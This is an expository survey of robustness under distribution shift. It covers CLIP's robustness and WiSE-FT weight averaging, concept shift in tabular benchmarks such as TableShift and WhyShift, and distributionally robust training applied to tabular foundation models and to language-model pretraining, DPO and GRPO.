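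CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately as possible causes of its robustness. The subsampling results had already ruled out the size of the training set as the cause. To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both models had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

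They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping a diverse set of images but removing most of the language. They pretrained a network on about 15 million Flickr images without captions, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and its effective robustness was similar.

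Contrastive losses, which pull matching pairs together as CLIP's does, gave little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet. Changing the prompt sentences sometimes raised effective robustness, but only as much as mixing in random guesses would, since a classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy under a shift. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounted for almost all of the robustness gain. If so, language helps indirectly, because captions let researchers train on diverse images that nobody has labelled by class.

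Later evidence suggests a somewhat larger role for language supervision or the training loss. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of image styles. More varied styles made both more robust, but the CLIP models remained more robust than the classifiers.

### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

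Users often fine-tune a pretrained model on their own task, and this can undo some of its robustness. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, measured the loss for a large CLIP model on ImageNet and five natural shifts derived from it. Their remedy, WiSE-FT, averages each weight of the zero-shot model, $\theta_0$, with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned model, $\theta_1$:

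$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with $\alpha=0.5$ for the averaged model.

| Model | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights averaged | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning all layers raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.6 points but lowered shifted accuracy by 4.8. The averaged model was the most accurate on both measures, but it only partly closed the gap that fine-tuning had opened between them. The gap was 3.2 points for the zero-shot model, 17.6 after full fine-tuning and 9.9 after averaging.

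Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks usually gives a useless network. But Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from the zero-shot weights, and accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between the two models. The reason is only partly understood. If only the last layer changes, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The averaged output then tends to match that of the more confident model, which they found was usually the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and the zero-shot model on shifted images.

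Weight averaging also makes it easier to choose settings without data from the target distribution. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but their accuracies under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points. Validation on ImageNet can't reliably detect such a difference. With averaging, $\alpha=0.5$ was close to optimal in most tests, and choosing $\alpha$ based on accuracy under shift would have added only 0.5 points to the 76.9% in the table.

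Weight averaging also helped on two WILDS tasks where zero-shot CLIP scored below 30%. Under distribution shift, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 points on wildlife photographs. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same averaging to language models that solve mathematics problems, but to keep their answers varied rather than to handle distribution shift.

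### Generalisation or coverage

The main objection to these results is that web-scale data may already contain the test conditions that are supposed to be new. ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, so sketches are a real shift for a model trained on it. But the web is full of sketches, and a CLIP model that recognises a sketched dog may have been trained on thousands of others.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They found near-duplicates in LAION for 3.1% of the images in a standard sketch test, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. For each test sketch, they measured its similarity to the closest ImageNet image and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that. This removed 8.3 million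 of the 201 million training images. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly 14% predicted by the trend line for ImageNet models.

Near matches therefore explain little of the gain, but this experiment left many other sketches in the data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) removed the whole category of renditions, which includes sketches, paintings and clip art. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used some of them to train classifiers that separate natural images from renditions. They found that at least 6.4% of the images in a training set pruned in the earlier study, about 12 million, were renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier confidently identified as natural. This model did noticeably worse on renditions, and Kempf and colleagues quote the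 finding that its robustness fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained models.

Kempf and colleagues measured how well a model handles a style missing from its training data when that data includes other styles. They trained CLIP models on data mixtures of similar size and tested them all on the same classes of sketches.

| Training data | Accuracy on test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Almost only natural images | 19.5 |
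| Other styles added, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes that are wrong answers in the test | 28.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes that don't appear in the test | 36.9 |
| Other styles, and sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 |

Adding images in other styles raised accuracy by 10.6 points even though the added data contained no sketches in the test's style, so some of the gain comes from generalisation. Adding sketches of the tested classes raised it by another 14.2 points, which comes from coverage. The distinction between generalisation and coverage isn't sharp, because the other styles included clip art and quick line drawings, and some styles helped much more than others.

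Partial coverage can also reduce accuracy. Adding sketches of some classes made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches of others, possibly because it learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes it had seen in that style. The models failed to generalise to quick line drawings even after training on all the other styles. Kempf and colleagues found that the models' internal features for these drawings overlapped little with those for other images.

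Whether the gain comes from coverage or generalisation matters for a hospital with a new type of scanner, because web collections may not contain any images from that scanner. It may not matter for a user whose target distribution is well represented on the web.

### Current multimodal models

Newer multimodal models, which combine an image network with a language model and answer questions in text, are still less accurate on out-of-distribution images despite broad training. On *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 86.7 on in-distribution images and 74.9 and 58.9 on two out-of-distribution sets. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. The scores can't be converted into effective robustness without a baseline of ordinary models, and the out-of-distribution images may simply be harder.

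Even in-distribution accuracy is difficult to establish for these models. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that about half of the models it evaluated classify ImageNet pictures better when they answer freely than when they choose from a list of classes. Contamination is another difficulty. *Reasoning Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) warns that a model that has memorised test questions may recognise slightly altered versions and look robust when it is not. *LAION-C* (2025) offers a test set designed to be out-of-distribution even for vision models trained on web-scale data.

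In-distribution accuracy may also predict performance under distribution shift less well than it did for ImageNet models. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models whose accuracies are within one point of each other. The models whose intermediate reasoning steps better matched the visual evidence lost 4–7% less under shift. The evidence comes from only eight models on three benchmarks.

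Removing concepts from the training data gives a more direct test of generalisation. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) does this for the adapter, the component that passes image features to the language model. The image network and the language model could each recognise zebras, but the combined model failed on them if the adapter's training data contained none.

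## How robust methods fare on tabular data from new places and years

CLIP models gained their robustness from training on hundreds of millions of captioned images. No comparable collection exists for tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a recorded variable. Patient records, loan files and census answers are often private, so researchers can't gather them from the web. Tables also tend to omit variables that affect the outcome, which makes concept shift more likely.

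In an invented example, a census table records people's age, education and occupation, but not whether they speak English well. Among people with one combination of answers, 60% of fluent speakers and 20% of the others earn more than $50,000. In California 90% of these people are fluent, so 56% earn more than $50,000. In Puerto Rico 20% are fluent, so 28% do. Fluency has the same effect on income in both places, but the table omits it, so the difference between the places appears as concept shift. A model trained on California data that predicts an income above $50,000 for everyone in this group is wrong for 72% of them in Puerto Rico.

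Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, suspect that tabular data behave differently from images mainly because of missing variables. A photograph usually contains most of what someone needs to name the object in it, so the relation between image and label rarely changes unless the labels are noisy.

### Dividing a drop between inputs and concept shift

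Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a way to estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from concept shift. Their method is called DISDE. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ in the training distribution $P$, and $R_Q(x)$ its expected loss on the same input in the target distribution $Q$. A comparison of the two makes sense only for inputs that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution $S$ of inputs, with density proportional to

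$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is high where an input is common in both. The rise in loss then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{concept shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}.$$

Suppose another hospital uses the home hospital's shadow rule. 80% of its patients have a shadow, compared with 20% at home, and the rule errs more often there than at home, both for patients with a shadow and for those without. The formula for $S$ gives the two groups equal weight because $0.2\times0.8 = 0.8\times0.2$.

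| Inputs | Relation to the outcome | Share with a shadow | Error with a shadow | Error without | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | 20% | 20% | 5% | 8% |
| Shared | Home | 50% | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Shared | New hospital | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| New hospital | New hospital | 80% | 30% | 10% | 26% |

The error rises by 18 points. In the last column, concept shift accounts for 7.5 of these points (42%), and changes in the inputs account for the other 10.5 (4.5 + 6).

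This share depends partly on the choice of $S$. The concept-shift part would be 6 points with the home hospital's inputs in place of the shared ones, and 9 points with the new hospital's. Cai and colleagues tried several definitions of $S$ and found that their qualitative conclusions changed little. $S$ also gives no weight to inputs that never occur in training, a limit that is harder to avoid. If the relation between those inputs and the outcome has changed, DISDE counts the effect as part of the input shift.

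Nobody can write down the densities when there are many variables, so DISDE trains a classifier to predict whether a row comes from the training or the target data. It gives the most weight to rows that look as if they came from the other dataset. The method needs enough labelled target data to evaluate a model, but less than is needed to train one.

The three parts call for different remedies. If the first part is large, the target has more of the cases that were already hard in training, and reweighting the training data may help. If the third part is large, the developer should collect examples of the unfamiliar inputs. A large concept-shift part may require new labels from the target, or a variable that the table lacks. In one test, a model that predicted employment from census data scored 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The model did not use education. In *Toward a inductive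 modeling language for distribution shifts* (2024 slides), Namkoong attributes the concept shift between the two states to this omission.

### TableShift

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compares 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The table gives the accuracy loss for the better of two tuned baselines, XGBoost and LightGBM. Both use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

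| Outcome to predict | What differs in the test data | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil answers the next question correctly | School | 34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home-equity loan | Estimated credit risk | 22.6 |
| Person has public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| College has a low completion rate | Type of institution | 11.2 |
| Intensive-care patient dies in hospital | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
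| Patient develops sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 |
| Diabetic patient returns within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| Child has high blood lead | Poverty level | 5.1 |
| Person has diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Person over 50 has hypertension | Body-mass category | 4.4 |
| Patient has a longer intensive-care stay | Type of insurance | 3.4 |
| Person voted for president | Region | 2.6 |
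| Household received food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
| Person is unemployed | Education level | 1.3 |
| Worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

The three tasks that test models on a new region have some of the smallest drops in accuracy, and the drop for voting has a standard error of about 1.6 points. No task tests models on a later year. Gardner and colleagues kept only datasets on which a tuned baseline lost accuracy, so the table doesn't show how often shifts reduce accuracy.

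For each method and task, the researchers tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. Across all tasks and methods, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. No method consistently beat the gradient-boosted trees on shifted data.

Chi-square DRO, CVaR and group DRO, all used here to train neural networks, tended to have smaller gaps between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift, as did IRM, CORAL and other domain generalisation methods. The gaps were smaller because in-distribution accuracy fell, with no gain in accuracy under shift. Group DRO with domains as groups and the domain generalisation methods also need training data from at least two domains, which only ten of the tasks provide.

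The four largest drops occurred in the four tasks where the frequency of the outcome changed most. In-distribution accuracy and the size of this change together explained over 99% of the variance in out-of-distribution accuracy. Yet methods designed for label shift didn't close the gaps, and often lowered both kinds of accuracy. This may be because outcome frequencies can change for many reasons, including a missing variable. In the census example, the share of high earners halves because fewer people are fluent. Such a change needn't be a pure label shift across the whole table.

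### WhyShift

Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the drops and their measure of concept shift. Liu and colleagues came to a different view with their benchmark, WhyShift, which uses five datasets from the US census and traffic records. For each pair of places they examined in detail, they trained 22 methods with 200 combinations of settings each. They trained more than 86,000 models in all.

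WhyShift first examined some popular benchmarks that train on the largest demographic group and test on the smallest, such as white men and non-white women. It measured relative regret, the percentage by which a model's target error exceeds the lowest error achievable by training on the target itself. For example, a model with 24% error where 20% is achievable has a relative regret of 20%. Relative regret was small on these benchmarks, so a model trained on one group was close to the best for the other. WhyShift therefore looked for shifts where the best model for the target differs from the best model for the training data.

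The table shows how much accuracy a tuned XGBoost model loses, how much of that loss DISDE attributes to concept shift, and how much of the variance in target accuracy is explained by a straight line fitted to all the models.

| Task | Shift | Drop (points) | Concept shift | Variance explained by the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 19% |
| Income | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 50% |
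| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 37% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 51% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 38% |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 4% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 75% |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 84% |

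The last row shows an artificial covariate shift that Liu and colleagues created by changing the mix of ages. Concept shift accounts for more than half of the drop in every natural shift between places.

The share of pairs in which concept shift dominates is less certain than the paper's headline suggests. In the December 2023 conference version, concept shift is reported to cause more than half of the drop in 87.2% of 169 pairs, and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. The introduction to that version says that 80% of the pairs lost accuracy "primarily" through concept shift, a figure Namkoong repeated in 2024. The paper describes the 169 pairs as those with a drop of over 8 points, but also gives 169 as the total number of pairs, which includes the New York pair, where the drop was 6.4 points. Either way, concept shift dominates in most pairs from these datasets, though it might not in medicine,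 which WhyShift leaves out.

There is much less evidence about later years. Changes in the inputs caused most of the drop in New York between 2010 and 2017, but the online retailer's promotion apparently reversed the meaning of a feature much faster. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) contrasts TableShift, which tests models across domains, with TabReD, a benchmark whose designers argue that all tabular data are inherently temporal and that models should be tested on data from after the training period.

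### Why the benchmarks disagree about the line

TableShift's correlation of 0.81 resembles the linear relation found for images, while most of WhyShift's pairs of places show no such relation. The two benchmarks measure different things, because Gardner and colleagues pooled 15 tasks and plotted one tuned model per method for each task, whereas Liu and colleagues plotted every combination of settings for one pair of places at a time.

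Pooling results from several tasks can produce a positive correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy that no single task has. Suppose three models score 90%, 91% and 92% in-distribution on an easy task, and 86%, 85% and 84% under shift. On a hard task, three models score 70%, 71% and 72% in-distribution, and 66%, 65% and 64% under shift. Within each task, accuracy under shift falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. Across all six points the correlation is 0.99, because both accuracies are high on the easy task and low on the hard one. The pooled correlation helps predict which tasks will have low accuracy after a shift, but a developer choosing between models for one task needs the correlation within that task.

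How well the line fits also depends on the type of shift. In WhyShift, it fits well for the two shifts that mainly change the inputs and poorly for the others. If the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same, a model that captures it better on the source data should usually do better elsewhere. Under concept shift that relation changes, so fitting the source relation more closely can take a model further from the target's. The share of concept shift doesn't fully explain the fit, however, since the line fits the taxi data much better than the accident data.

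### What DRO contributed

WhyShift tested CVaR, chi-square and group DRO, and outlier-resistant versions of the first two. These methods were competitive on the Hawaii, Bogotá and age shifts and did worse than other methods on the rest. Their accuracy varied greatly with their settings. Tree ensembles, such as XGBoost, did well on six of the seven main shifts but lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other methods. Methods that rebalance classes or groups, including Just Train Twice, did about as well as the XGBoost model they were built on.

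This comparison did not separate the effect of the training method from that of the model class, because the DRO methods trained neural networks while many of their competitors used trees. Namkoong presented an analysis of 10,000 DRO models that varied the model class, the distance, the radius and the rule for choosing settings. The model class mattered most, and trees performed far better than the other classes. The effect of the uncertainty set varied with the outcome being predicted. DRO was unreliable even when judged by accuracy in the worst-performing state.

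In August 2025, Wang, Liu and colleagues revised the study as *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, extending it to eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. They conclude that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones, and that model class and tuning affect performance more than the type or radius of the uncertainty set.

Missing variables help to explain this. In the census example, a chi-square set of radius 0.16 around California is large enough to contain Puerto Rico's 28% share of high earners. But it also contains a place where the share is 84%, which is equally far from California's 56%. If the model predicts a probability and is scored by log loss, the prediction with the lowest worst-case loss over the set is 50%. This lowers the loss in Puerto Rico only from 0.75 to 0.69, whereas predicting the local share would lower it to 0.59. DRO hedges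 against shifts in both directions because there is no way to tell from the Californian data which one will occur.

Namkoong found a similar mismatch in real data, where the worst-case distributions that DRO constructed from Californian data did not resemble actual states. Training tree models on the worst case from a KL set improved accuracy in the worst of 50 states on the health-insurance task, but sharply reduced accuracy over the states as a whole. Restricting the adversary instead to a few variables known to shift gave results that varied a lot with the choice of variables.

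### What a little target data adds

Even a small labelled sample from the target can help in choosing a method's settings when the training data are not enough. Liu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing each method's settings for the move from California to Puerto Rico. Three used only Californian validation data and gave similar results, whether they selected by average accuracy, worst-subgroup accuracy, or how evenly the model performed across subgroups. The fourth used validation data from Puerto Rico and substantially improved both DRO and the tree ensembles, but did little for the rebalancing methods.

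Target data can also be used for training. Liu and colleagues trained one model on each place's data, reweighted both samples to the shared distribution, and fitted a small decision tree to find where the two models' predictions differed most. They differed most for college-educated people in jobs such as management, business and education. The researchers then added 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data, chosen either at random or from this region. The targeted sample raised test accuracy more than the random one across five kinds of model. However, finding the region also requires labelled target data, so the method needs more than 250 labels in total.

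The occupations suggested that language might be the missing variable, and the census does record how well people speak English. The table compares the XGBoost model with and without this variable, using the accuracies in Liu and colleagues' July 2023 version. (The conference version has 81.4% and 71.8% in the first row.)

| Variables | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|
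| Original | 81.7% | 71.4% |
| English proficiency added | 81.8% | 79.7% |

Adding one column to the data removed about four-fifths of the performance drop from California to Puerto Rico, and all 22 methods improved. The column helped because someone chose it knowing how the two places differ. It made no significant difference in South Dakota.

### Robust adaptation of tabular foundation models

If the model class matters more than the uncertainty set, DRO might do better with a stronger model. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many datasets, often synthetic. They take a labelled training table as context and predict new rows without further training. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) applies DRO to one of these models, TabPFN-3.

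To classify a new row $x$, TabPFN gives each labelled context row $i$ an attention weight $\alpha_i(x)$. The weights sum to 1, and the predicted probability of an outcome is the total weight on rows that have it:

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\alpha_i(x).$$

A model may base its prediction for a row from a rare group mostly on rows from other groups. In a simulation with two common and two rare groups, rows from the rare groups placed a median of only 23% of their attention on their own group. The DR-TFM method retrains only a component that adjusts these attention weights, which has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. It needs no group labels. One version clusters the training rows within each outcome class and applies group DRO to the clusters. After this adaptation, the median for rare groups rose to 56%.

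The other version first makes predictions from several subsets of the training data. Its uncertainty set contains mixtures of those predictions and lets the inputs move a limited distance. The table gives both versions' results as percentages. The ACS Income columns use census data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan.

| Method | Five benchmarks, mean | Five benchmarks, worst group | ACS Income, same state, mean | Same state, worst group | ACS Income, new state, mean | New state, worst group |
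|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 72.9 | 46.0 | 79.1 | 66.1 | 78.2 | 64.3 |
| TabPFN-3 | 73.8 | 47.9 | 79.6 | 66.8 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| DR-TFM, clusters | 79.3 | 72.6 | 79.2 | 71.1 | 78.5 | 68.3 |
| DR-TFM, subsets | 79.1 | 69.3 | 80.0 | 71.2 | 79.2 | 71.9 |

On the five benchmarks, the cluster version raised worst-group accuracy by more than 26 points over XGBoost. TabPFN alone raised it by about two, so most of the improvement came from the robust adaptation. When Kim and colleagues retrained the same small component with ERM, worst-group accuracy stayed at 47.3%. Both robust versions took about half a minute per result, while ordinary fine-tuning of TabPFN took three and a half minutes.

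The size of the gain depends partly on how performance is measured. Each group combines an outcome with an attribute such as sex, and the mean gives every group equal weight, so a method that predicts the rarer outcome more often can raise both scores. Clustering within outcome classes lets DRO rebalance the classes as well as the hidden groups. In the earlier benchmark without group labels, balancing the classes had already produced much of the possible gain. The comparison with ERM doesn't separate the effect of rebalancing the classes from that of rebalancing the hidden groups.

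The transfers between states were also mild, lowering XGBoost's mean accuracy by only about one point, far less than the move to Puerto Rico did. These tests are therefore better evidence about unequal performance within a population than about performance in new places. The results also depended on the training state. When the models were trained on Massachusetts data, XGBoost had higher worst-group accuracy than both versions of DR-TFM in Massachusetts (76.4%, against 70.9% and 72.8%) and in Michigan (72.0%, against 66.4% and 70.5%).

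## Distributionally robust training of language models

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In later stages, together called post-training, it learns to imitate example answers, to favour responses that people prefer and to solve problems whose answers a program can check. The data vary in source or difficulty at every stage, so researchers have tried DRO at each one. The groups of data in these studies range from whole collections of text to a few words within one answer.

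### Choosing the mix of text for pretraining

A pretraining collection might combine web pages, chat messages and program code. If each source is treated as a group, group DRO protects against a change in their proportions, such as users asking for far more code than the training text contained. It does not help with a kind of text that is missing from every source.

Słowik and Bottou's point about comparing losses between groups applies here, because some text is harder to predict than other text, however good the model is. Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 3.0 on chat messages and 1.0 on code, and a partly trained model has a loss of 3.1 on chat and 1.6 on code. Its loss is higher on chat, but can fall by only 0.1 there, compared with 0.6 on code. One round of the group DRO algorithm with a step size of 1 would still raise the weight on chat from 0.5 to 0.82.

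The remedy is again to subtract a number from each source's loss. Here it is the loss of a reference model, with parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, on the same source:

$$\min_\theta\max_g\big\{R_g(\theta)-R_g(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big\},$$

where $R_g$ is the expected loss on source $g$. The difference is called the excess loss. If the reference model achieves the lowest possible losses, the excess is 0.1 on chat and 0.6 on code, and the same round of updates gives code a weight of 0.62. In that ideal case the excess loss is the model's regret, so this objective is called minimax regret. A real reference model is only a stand-in for the best one. If its loss on code were 1.5, the excess there would be 0.1, the same as on chat, and the adversary would have no reason to favour code.

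DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023) uses excess loss to choose the pretraining mix. It trains a small reference model on an initial mix, then trains a second small model with group DRO on the excess loss and averages the source weights over that run. A larger model then trains with ERM on text in those proportions. Searching with small models takes little compute, but the resulting mix may not suit a large model, which may easily learn sources that a small model learns poorly.

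### Training on people's preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on comparisons. Each comparison has a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that someone preferred and a response $y^-$ that they liked less. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the same probability under a fixed reference model. The margin and the loss are

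$$M_\theta=\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big),\qquad \ell=\log\big(1+e^{-M_\theta}\big).$$

If $\beta=0.1$ and training has made the preferred response 20 times as likely as before and the rejected response half as likely, the margin is $0.1\times\log 40=0.37$. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.53.

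Ordinary DPO minimises the average of this loss over the recorded comparisons, and the robust version minimises its worst expected value over an uncertainty set. Ramesh and colleagues applied group DRO to such comparisons in 2024. In 2025, Xu and colleagues put a Wasserstein set (WDPO) or a KL set (KLDPO) around the whole distribution of comparisons. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, split the shift into three levels, each with its own radius. At the group level, the proportions of the groups change, as in group DRO, but stay within a set distance of the training proportions. At the prompt level, people in a group ask different things. TPO models this by moving each prompt's numerical representation and penalising the squared distance, much as Sinha and colleagues did with images. At the preference level, the same two responses to the same prompt get a different verdict, which is a concept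 shift.

The preference level has a simple solution. Suppose the adversary may reverse each verdict with a probability of up to $\rho$. Reversing a verdict changes the loss from $\log(1+e^{-M})$ to $\log(1+e^{M})$, an increase of exactly $M$. The adversary therefore reverses as much as it can when the margin is positive and nothing when it is negative, and the worst-case loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-M})+\rho\,\max(M,0).$$

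Under ordinary DPO, a larger margin always lowers the loss. Here the best margin is $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or 2.94 at $\rho=0.05$, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the recorded verdict. It is the same for every comparison in a group, because the data do not show which verdicts will change. If a new population disagreed with most of the recorded verdicts, $\rho$ would have to exceed one half to cover it. The best margin would then be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the comparisons.

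Jian and Yang proved that the learned parameters approach the optimal parameters for the robust objective at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the size of the smallest group. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as much data. The proof assumes a model whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation.

#### Tests under simulated shifts

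Jian and Yang tested TPO on short texts that express emotions. They clustered the data into six groups and took the preferences from reward functions rather than people. To create the shifts, they changed the mix of groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and blended two reward functions in new proportions. The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model favours the preferred response.

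| Method | No shift | Groups | Prompts | Preferences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| WDPO | 84.1 | 78.9 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| TPO, group level only | 77.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompt level only | 83.8 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 79.7 |
| TPO, preference level only | 78.3 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| TPO, all levels | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.3 | 79.9 |

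Moving the prompts produced most of the benefit. On its own, it came within 0.3 points of the full method under the combined shift and beat the full method when only the preferences changed. The group level, which is essentially group DRO, added little by itself. TPO's lead over DPO was largest with no shift, at 7.3 points, and was 3.5 points under the combined shift. Much of the gain may therefore come from less overfitting, as with other Wasserstein methods.

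The ranking also depends on the model. WDPO had higher worst-group accuracy than DPO in all five conditions on Qwen, but lower in four of the five on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

Jian and Yang tested their larger Llama models, with up to 8 billion parameters, only on a general leaderboard of six tasks, and compared them only with DPO. The clearest gain was in following instructions, where the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 75.4 to as much as 79.6, depending on the preference radius. Most other scores moved by a point or less. Jian and Yang did not control how the leaderboard's tasks differ from the training data, so these scores measure general ability more than robustness to a known shift.

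### Reinforcement learning on problems of varying difficulty

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train language models on problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. GRPO converts each score into an advantage by subtracting the average for that problem and dividing by the standard deviation. The "group" in its name is the set of attempts at one problem and is unrelated to the groups in group DRO. If all attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

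Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group problems by how well the model does on them. For each problem, they record how often at least one of eight attempts has recently succeeded, then sort the problems into ten bins by this pass rate. Sorting the problems this way requires no labels, and problems move between bins as the model improves. The distribution shift here is a change in the mix of difficulties.

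They propose two methods and test them separately. The prompt method follows the logic of group DRO. It keeps a moving average $S_b$ of the loss in each bin and multiplies the advantages in that bin by $\exp(0.65\,S_b)$, up to a cap. Below the cap, a bin whose average loss is higher by 1 gets 1.9 times the weight.

However, a high weight doesn't necessarily mean a hard problem. Advantages average to zero within each problem, so under the paper's definition of the loss, the bins' losses differ only because the model has changed since it made the attempts and because of a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. Late in training, the weight was concentrated on bins with pass rates of about 60–90%, which Panaganti and colleagues call the reasoning frontier. The method is therefore closer to a curriculum, which selects problems the model is ready to learn from, than to protection for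 the problems it fails most.

The other method changes the number of attempts per problem while keeping the average at four. Suppose bin $b$ contains a share $q_b$ of the problems, and one attempt there gives a learning signal with variance $v_b$. With $n_b$ attempts per problem, the overall noise is roughly

$$\sum_b q_b\,\frac{v_b}{n_b},$$

and for a fixed average number of attempts it is lowest when $n_b$ is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. If two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9, the best split is two attempts and six, which lowers the noise from 1.25 to 1.0. The algorithm approximates this by putting a price on each attempt and raising the price when the budget is exceeded. Panaganti and colleagues call this component an adversary too, but it works in the learner's favour, so it doesn't correspond to a worst case over distributions.

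They trained Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt method | Attempts method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The paper's headline gains of 9% to 13% are relative to GRPO's score and equal 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points. Single-attempt accuracy, averaged over the paper's six benchmark columns, rose by 2.5 to 5.5 points. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which can inflate every method's results. GRPO is the only baseline in this comparison, so it is unclear whether a simpler rule for skipping problems that are already solved would do as well.

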